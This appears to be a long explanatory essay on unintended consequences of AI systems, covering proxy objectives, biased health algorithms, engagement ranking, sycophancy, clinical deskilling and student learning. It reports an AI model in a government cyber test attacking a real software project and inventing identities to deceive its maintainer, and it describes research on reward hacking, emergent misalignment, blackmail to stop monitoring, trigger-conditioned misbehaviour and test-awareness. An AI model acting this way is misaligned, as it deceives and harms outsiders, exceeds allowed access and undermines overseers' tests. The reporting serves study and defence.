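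In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had been complacent about computers because he thought they would always be very limited. Samuel had a good case in 1981, when nearly all computers followed instructions that someone had written. But the safety record of those computers is weak evidence about systems that work out their own methods.

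### Four purposes in one system

The UK government tests advanced AI models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) defines a model's alignment as whether it reliably acts as intended, including staying within the limits people have set. The definition is sensible, but it leaves open whose intentions count.

Suppose a school buys a tutoring program that runs on a language model. The model's developer wants a product that many businesses will pay for, and trained the model to produce answers that people rated highly. The school, which is the deployer, wants its pupils to learn algebra. A pupil, the user, wants to finish his homework before dinner. When he asks for the solutions, the model supplies them. The answers are the kind that people rate highly, and the developer keeps a customer, but the pupil learns no algebra. That is an unintended consequence of the school's decision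 to buy the program, but not of the pupil's decision to use it, because he got what he wanted.

Unlike the other three purposes, the objective isn't something anybody wishes for; engineers choose it as a stand-in for what they want. A model may score well on the objective while defeating the engineers' purpose, a failure researchers call reward hacking. Even a well-chosen objective doesn't determine what the trained model will do, because several habits may earn the same score in training but lead to different behaviour later. The scores alone can't show which habit the model has acquired.

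In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) also count at least four players, but theirs are the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society. Their list doesn't separate the school from the pupil, but it does include people outside the arrangement, such as a classmate who did the homework alone and now ranks below the pupil who didn't.

### Can a machine have a purpose?

Merton's definition of purposive action requires both a motive and a choice. The developer's decision to sell the model and the school's decision to buy it easily fit this definition. When the model acts as an agent, it may list several ways to proceed and take one, which looks like a choice, but it is much less clear that it has a motive.

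Philosophers and engineers disagree about what a motive or purpose requires. In 1943 Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow proposed that a machine has a purpose if it uses signals from its goal to correct its course. By this standard a homing torpedo has a purpose, unlike a clock, and so does an AI agent that keeps rewriting a program until it passes its tests. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a more demanding standard, that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming it has them. John Searle thought neither standard was enough. He held that any meaning or purpose a computer seems to have comes from people, just as a shopping list is about milk only because a person wrote it to buy milk.

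We can call a result unintended without settling this, since the people who built and deployed the system had purposes. The disagreement matters more for predicting what the system will do. An engineer can predict where an irrigation canal will carry water without asking what the canal is for. But the Chinese officials who had to meet birth targets found their own ways of meeting them, so predicting their behaviour required asking what would meet the target, including methods nobody had mentioned. We have to ask the same about an AI agent, whether or not it wants anything.

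### An attack during a test

In July 2026 AISI gave seven AI models a hacking challenge: to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It let them use the real internet to download tools, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test and created false identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the runs within about an hour, and has found no resulting harm.

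AISI was both deployer and user. It intended the internet access but not the attack, and it wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. It also admitted that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. So AISI had permitted some risk, in de Zwart's sense, and had not noticed that risk growing.

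AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. These mistakes only partly explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in some runs where the models had all the instructions they needed.

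AISI could have foreseen that a model might go beyond its task. In April Anthropic had published a risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which noted that it sometimes took "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success" and had become better at getting round restrictions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that AISI compared its incident to a security disclosure by OpenAI on 21 July, four days before the misbehaviour began. But four days is very little time to redesign a test, and it would have been harder to foresee that a model would invent people to deceive a stranger.

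Anthropic did not intend the attack either. It offered Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, for defensive security work. It knew more than AISI about the model's tendencies, but AISI controlled the network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) stresses that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards used on the company's general-release models were off. Both points are true, but they do not explain why the model used that freedom to attack.

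The maintainer belonged to what Critch and Russell call the "rest of society", and had no part in the test and no reason to expect it.

### What the model stated and what it did

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the attack for AISI by replaying it in a simulation. A model's work on a long task usually becomes too long for it to handle at once, so software condenses the work into a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

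After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But whenever the researchers let it continue, it attacked, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

While working, the model often wrote that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took to mean that the maintainer was an AI too. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was not real. If the model had just been careless, we would expect some of its mistakes to support the opposite view. The researchers call this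 pattern motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive was to finish the task. They add that their evidence is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model, and the text a model writes while working may not show what drives its behaviour.

The results also bear on Dennett's standard. Someone who assumed that Mythos 5 would do whatever seemed likely to finish the task would have predicted its behavior correctly, while a prediction based on its answers about harm would have been badly wrong. This is some reason to say that it had a purpose, although nobody at Anthropic or AISI had wanted it to pursue that purpose at a stranger's expense.

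Replays also help with the problem of causal imputation. Investigators can run an AI model again with one condition changed, whereas nobody can rerun China's history without the one-child policy. Anthropic did this by changing the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The choice of model was therefore a cause of the attack, as was the internet access, without which no model could have reached the project.

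These replays start partway through, after Mythos 5 had spent a long time on the challenge, so they can't show how often another model would have reached that point. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while none of the others did so in more than 8 per cent. But GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real ones.

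Anthropic's later models hardly ever attacked, but they were also much more likely to recognise when their conduct was being tested, and they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. The scenarios all involved hacking challenges. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes a statement in which Anthropic accepted that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to such incidents.

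Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models gained access to real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. In AISI's test, by contrast, internet access was planned.

### Merton's factors in AI development

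Each of Merton's reasons for failing to anticipate a result has at least a rough counterpart in AI.

| Merton's factor | An instance from AI |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | AISI did not know that a model would use internet access to deceive a stranger. |
| Error | AISI relied on a judgement about internet access that it had made for weaker models. |
| Immediate interest | In February 2023 Microsoft rushed out a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, to challenge Google. Within days it had to limit the length of conversations because long ones were producing hostile replies. |
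| Basic values | In 2022 the company Stability AI, which championed openness, released an image generator for anyone to download. Some people used it to make pornographic images of real people without their consent. |
| Public prediction | In 2025 Anthropic found that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned a fictional company. The company came from published research on how AI might deceive its developers. |

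The match for error is close, because AISI described roughly the kind of habit that Merton had in mind.

Merton's actors were mostly ignorant of the world in which they acted, whereas AI developers also lack knowledge of the thing they have made. This is not entirely new, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. But an AI system, unlike aspirin, can try another way to reach its goal when the first one fails.

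Microsoft was in a hurry, but we can't be sure that haste was the cause. The company wrote that it had not fully envisaged people using the chatbot for entertainment, and a slower company might have missed this too. Stability AI fits Merton's fourth factor rather poorly, partly because openness was good for its business. It also supplied a filter and a licence that banned harmful uses, so it must have expected some misuse and released the program anyway.

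The last row is the loosest match, because Claude Opus 4 had picked up details from research transcripts in its training data rather than reacting to a forecast.

The table has no row for motivated reasoning because it covers developers and testers. But Mythos 5's argument that its target was not real closely resembles the bias Merton expected in people who badly want a result.

### Sorting harms by who expected them

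Merton asked why people fail to anticipate a result. Critch and Russell instead sort society-wide harms from AI by who created the technology and what its creators expected. They first ask whether a single group, such as a company or an army, is accountable for the technology. If no one is, they call the problem diffusion of responsibility. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many firms reacted to one another and cut the value of American shares by more than a trillion dollars in minutes. Like the segregation in Schelling's model, the crash was an unplanned result of many separate decisions.

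If one group is accountable, the next questions are about what it expected. Technology that its creators did not expect to matter much may turn out "bigger than expected". Technology that they expected to have a large effect but not to pose a substantial risk may turn out "worse than expected". If they expected a substantial risk but didn't intend harm, Critch and Russell call their conduct wilful indifference. Intended harms, which Critch and Russell divide into those committed by criminals and those committed by states, fall outside the subject of unintended consequences.

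Wilful indifference covers roughly the same cases as de Zwart's permitted outcomes, but the name implies indifference in all of them. One company might release a diagnostic system that it expects to miss some cancers, after careful trials showing that doctors miss more. Another might hide evidence that its product makes people ill. Both foresaw a harm they didn't want and went ahead, so both belong in this category, although only the second was indifferent.

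All of these questions are about the creators, so the scheme has no obvious place for a deployer. The July attack did far too little damage to qualify as a harm to society, but applying the scheme to it is still useful. Anthropic created Mythos 5, knew that models of this kind sometimes took worrying steps to finish a task, and did not want anyone attacked. That points to wilful indifference, a harsh description of a company that had restricted access to the model. AISI did not create the model but connected it to the internet, and for AISI the result was worse than expected.

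Critch and Russell illustrate "worse than expected" with an invented email assistant that suggests replies. The assistant learns from which suggestions people send, and people send more of them when it makes them nervous about offending someone. Over several years, users become more anxious and easier to offend. The company never wanted this, and the users thought the assistant was helping them through awkward situations. The company had counted how many suggestions people sent, and later wished it had also asked them how they felt about their email.

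## What happens when an AI system pursues a measurable substitute for the goal?

The company in Critch and Russell's example counted email suggestions because its software recorded them, but it had no data on how anxious its users were. Most AI developers have this problem. Training requires a score for each of perhaps millions of outputs, and a computer must calculate each score from data it already has, so engineers train on a proxy for the goal.

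Sometimes the true goal would take too long to calculate, or nobody can write it down. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of an institution that wants good scientists. It settles for scientific impact, but that is also hard to measure, so it counts citations.

### Picking the highest score

El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat a proxy score as the sum of two parts, true value and error. Suppose that for every option both parts are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and about two-thirds of draws between -1 and 1. An option picked at random is worth 0 on average. The best-scoring of 1,000 options scores about 4.6 on average, of which about 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. The split is even because the two parts have the same distribution and so contribute equally, on average,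 to a high total.

The chosen option is worth less than its score, but 2.3 is still much better than 0. With a perfect measure, the best of 1,000 options would be worth about 3.2, so choosing by the proxy achieves roughly 70 per cent of the possible value. Choosing from more options increases the value further. The best-scoring of a million options scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

The result is worse if bad options tend to have larger errors, as when the dullest videos have the most exaggerated titles. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for normal distributions that allows value and error to be correlated. If value has variance *a* (the square of its standard deviation), error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, each extra point of score brings an average gain of (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) points of value. With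 *a* and *b* both 1 and *c* zero, the gain is one half, as above. If *b* rises to 4, the gain falls to one fifth. If *c* is also −1.5, so that worse options tend to have larger errors, the gain is minus one quarter, and options with higher scores are worse on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi concentrate on cases where value varies more than error, and this reversal cannot happen in those cases.

Normal distributions also make huge errors rare. An error more than six standard deviations above the average occurs about once in a billion draws. Real scoring systems have bugs and loopholes, which can produce much larger errors much more often. Suppose a second proxy measures true value perfectly, except that a bug adds an enormous random amount to the score of one option in 1,000. The table shows the average true value of the highest-scoring option.

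| Options compared | Proxy with normal errors | Proxy with a rare bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The proxy with the bug works better for choosing among 10 or 100 options. Among 10,000, at least one option almost certainly has the bug, and the option with the highest score is worth no more than one picked at random. Engineers who compared the two proxies in a small trial would therefore choose the wrong one for large-scale training.

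Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. If value and error are independent, and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values, the expected value approaches that of a random choice as selection gets stricter. It can't fall below that while the two are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that strict selection can do unlimited harm if extreme errors become more common as options get worse, even when the errors have the same variance for every option.

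They also suggest a rule of thumb for cases where huge errors are fairly common. Even if a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, where 1 is a perfect match, nobody should use it to pick out fewer than about the top 14 per cent of options. A measure can therefore match the goal closely across all the options and still be a poor guide to the few at the top.

### Cost in place of sickness

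American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Many use commercial software to find these patients. Industry estimates suggest that software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients with the same score had 3.8.

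The software did not use race, and it predicted well how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. At any given score, care for Black and white patients cost about the same. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how sick Black patients were. They made up 17.7 per cent of the patients the software selected automatically, and the researchers estimated that they would have made up 46.5 per cent if Black and white patients with the same score had been equally sick.

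The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, in the same way but with different objectives. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
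| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look similar on the usual tests, and a developer could defend choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but their choices corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

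The manufacturer does not seem to have anticipated this. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients, found the same bias, and worked with the researchers on a new objective that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. A company that had knowingly accepted the bias would probably have been less helpful. Predicting cost was also standard across the industry, and a professional comparison of ten leading products had judged them by how well they predicted it. But the manufacturer could easily have found out that American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, since researchers had known this for at least two decades.

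The researchers and the manufacturer planned to include their improvements in a later version. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that bars hospitals and insurers receiving federal money from discriminating through the tools they use to guide care. A company that predicts cost today without checking whom this disadvantages can hardly claim that the bias was unforeseeable, so the bias is much closer to an outcome the company permitted.

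### What Twitter amplified

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicting what users will do with them. In 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. The company hoped that people would engage with what they wanted to see.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm chose for each user. The researchers compared these with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users answered questions about all the posts, in random order.

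The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices.

When asked whether they wanted to see posts like these, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less than the recent ones, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a weak but useful proxy for what people said they wanted, except in politics, where it was misleading, probably because people reply to political posts that annoy them.

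Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same posts by what each user said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and attacks on the user's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Stated wishes are therefore also a poor proxy if the goal is less hostile politics. Hostility fell much further when the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts by putting the less hostile one first.

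The audit shows what the algorithm selected at one moment, but not how it affected people over time. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties. The experiments changed only some users' feeds, so they could not detect whether engagement ranking leads people to write angrier posts.

This result probably didn't surprise the industry. Critics had complained about the problem for years, and documents leaked from Facebook in 2021 showed that its staff had warned managers that the ranking rewarded outrage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, one of whom worked at Google at the time, report that some of the company's reviewers delayed their paper because it named YouTube among the platforms with this problem, though the reviewers didn't object to its naming other companies. This shows that people inside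 Google knew of the accusation, but it doesn't prove that YouTube caused harm.

Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked the posts they saw. The company therefore had a reason to keep the algorithm, and it seems to have permitted the extra anger. It may not have needed to. Northwestern University (2026) reports a test of a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to the most prolific accounts. People who used this feed saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

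### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals. In April 2025 it updated one of these models, GPT-4o, and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

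The new version praised its users too much. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests used in the launch decision measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought that the model felt "slightly off", mostly because of its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test and trial results and launched the update.

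The trial was a poor check because, like the training signal, it measured whether users liked the answers, so flattery raised both scores. The testers could notice the problem because they were judging something else.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added tests for flattery and said it would treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the metrics looked good.

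OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged flattery. Researchers at Anthropic had also reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. But nobody had flagged flattery in this update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. The company had accepted a vague risk without anticipating how bad the result would be.

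Withdrawing one update did not end the problem. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering advice about a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. A company that relied on such ratings would train its models to give more of this advice.

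### When a model learns to cheat

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. This is a standard example of reward hacking. Language models now do something similar when developers train them to write software and score the results with automatic tests. Instead of solving the problem, a model may pass the tests by copying the expected answers into its program or by making the program stop before the tests run.

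The obvious harm is bad software. Since 2025, researchers have found that such training can also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to programming.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. About 20 per cent of the model's answers to a selected set of ordinary questions were then misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The figure was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

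The effect did not appear when the researchers trained the model on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the result. The researchers suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply. A model that learns to sabotage unsuspecting users may learn to be a malicious assistant in general.

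Reward hacking can have an effect similar to that of the bad examples Betley and colleagues supplied. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct solution would usually fail. They gave it hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time. It also became more willing to use blackmail to stop a company from monitoring it, and to frame a colleague for breaking the law.

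Two remedies worked. The first was to close the loopholes so that cheating earned no reward. The second, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but in other situations it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Another team had found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested.

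A third remedy made misalignment worse. Before the training on programming problems, Jose and Stastny trained the model on some 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. By contrast, artificial documents about well-behaved AI had improved a model's behaviour in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can teach a model a new association but do not easily replace one it already has, such as a link between cheating and bad character.

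Other remedies may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. They found similar hidden effects after further training on good examples and after inoculation prompting, though both reduced the misbehaviour overall. The usual test questions are themselves a proxy for good behaviour, and a model can get a perfect score on them while behaving badly elsewhere.

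This makes it hard to judge a remedy that seems to work completely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes one such remedy, in which researchers suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity throughout training.

That paper (2026) reports that misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. This is a large effect, but Dubiński and colleagues also found no misaligned answers to standard questions in models that misbehaved when given the right cue.

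Researchers also disagree about how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently, and that stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90 per cent of the performance on the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because misalignment and skill at the task did not develop at clearly separate times in their model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rates depend substantially on the choice of judge and threshold, and that the cause is still disputed.

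Betley and colleagues did not expect their first result, and there is little sign that anyone else did. Developers now know about it, and Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models. A developer who does this expects some cheating to get through, and so permits it while trying to limit its unwanted wider effects.

### When proxies work

Developers still need proxies because they usually have nothing else to use. A doctor who chooses patients by judgement also relies on signs of need, such as how ill someone looks, and the doctors in Obermeyer's study did little better than the software. The remedy there was a better proxy. Sometimes the proxy hardly differs from the goal, as with Samuel's draughts program, where the goal was to win the game.

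Even a flawed proxy can be very useful if huge errors are rare. Many chatbots learn from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two reward models and found that they mostly looked close to normally distributed, with no clear sign of the extreme errors that would make it useless to select only the highest-scoring answers. This may help explain why such training has worked as well as it has. The researchers caution that the errors are probably related to an answer's true value, as flattery illustrates.

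The outcome also depends on how strongly the system optimizes the substitute. In earlier experiments with reward models, the quality of the answers first rose and then fell as training continued, while the score kept rising. A developer who measures quality separately can stop training near the peak.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies. Suppose we average four proxies, each with an independent normal error as large as the one in the first example. The best-scoring of 1,000 options is worth about 2.9 instead of 2.3, close to the 3.2 that a perfect measure would give. But if all four share the same error, averaging them doesn't help. For example, adding a user survey to OpenAI's thumbs-up signal would not have helped much if people who enjoyed flattery also praised it in the survey.

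Developers can also add a neglected effect to the objective. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) recommend treating such effects as economists treat pollution, by identifying who is harmed and including that harm in the calculation. In their example, a company gives employees time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue, and loses the conversations they used to have while waiting. The company could deduct points from the score for each lost conversation, but the number of conversations is another proxy, and it would not distinguish a useful exchange about work from a complaint about the queue.

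## How do people, firms and other machines respond to AI systems?

OpenAI could remove the flattery from ChatGPT by changing the model, but that remedy doesn't help when a system works as intended and the unexpected effects come from how others respond to it. Peltzman argued that drivers took more risks once they had seat belts. Researchers have since looked for similar responses to AI among doctors, students, businesses and other AI systems.

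### Doctors who got used to help

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Across 20 randomised trials, such software raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by about 8 percentage points.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the doctors' unaided performance before and after its introduction. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced,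 with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and looked less carefully when there were none.

The main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking and no comparison with centres that never introduced AI.

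Detection with the software *on* was 25.3 per cent, which is also lower than before it arrived. If AI had harmed only the doctors' unaided work, we would expect the aided rate to be higher than before. The difference could be due to chance, or busier doctors or healthier patients may have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest from the same figures that the randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the unaided groups had also been using it.

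In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
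| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in either group. But the less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss. A few of them also did fewer than 30 examinations in that phase.

The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians no longer used it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. In that case, the Polish doctors had become less attentive while help was usually available, but had not lost a skill.

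Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas over three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered only one hospital, and the research team included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the AI's marks distract doctors by pointing out tiny growths that rarely matter. The adenoma detection rate is a proxy for preventing cancer, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that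 AI detection reduces cancer or deaths from it.

In 2019, two years before the Polish centres installed the software, Europe's society for endoscopy warned of the danger of losing skill. The size of the effect is still unknown. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

### Better homework and worse exams

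The pupil in our earlier example had a tutoring program solve his algebra homework. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a similar use of AI, with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and held back the answers, and a third had no AI.

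The plain chatbot raised practice grades by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI its pupils did 17 per cent worse than the third group, who had never had AI. The tutoring version raised practice grades by 127 per cent and avoided most of the harm, but its pupils did only about as well in the exam as the third group. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would therefore have greatly overestimated how much both versions helped pupils learn.

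The experiment covered a few sessions in one subject, and each exam came soon after the practice. The plain chatbot was also wrong about half the time, much more often than current models are. Later studies have looked at longer periods and newer systems.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and their homework time fell by 30 per cent. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent within six months, and the full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. But the students chose when to start, and those who were losing interest in school, whose marks would have dropped anyway, may have been more likely to turn to AI. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* adds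 that the students reported their own AI use, and that about 80 per cent were using it by the end, which left few non-users for comparison.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026) uses records from an online mathematics platform to make a better comparison, between word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, and graphing problems, which are harder to enter. FutureEd reports that accuracy on word problems in supervised tests fell from about 80 to about 60 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, while accuracy on graphing problems did not decline. If school closures during the pandemic had caused the fall, accuracy on graphing problems should have fallen too. However, the study infers AI use from the type of problem and does not observe it directly.

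Some randomised experiments have found that AI helps students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use ordinary chatbots scored 7.2 points higher out of 100 on a test taken without AI. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance could explain this gap. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 57th percentile. Many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors.

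Time probably explains part of the disagreement. Undergraduates in a supervised room had little to gain by finishing early, whereas the Chinese students cut their homework time from 64 minutes to 45. According to Contractor and Reyes, the losses in China were concentrated among the students who finished fastest. Exam results were just as good for students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as non-users.

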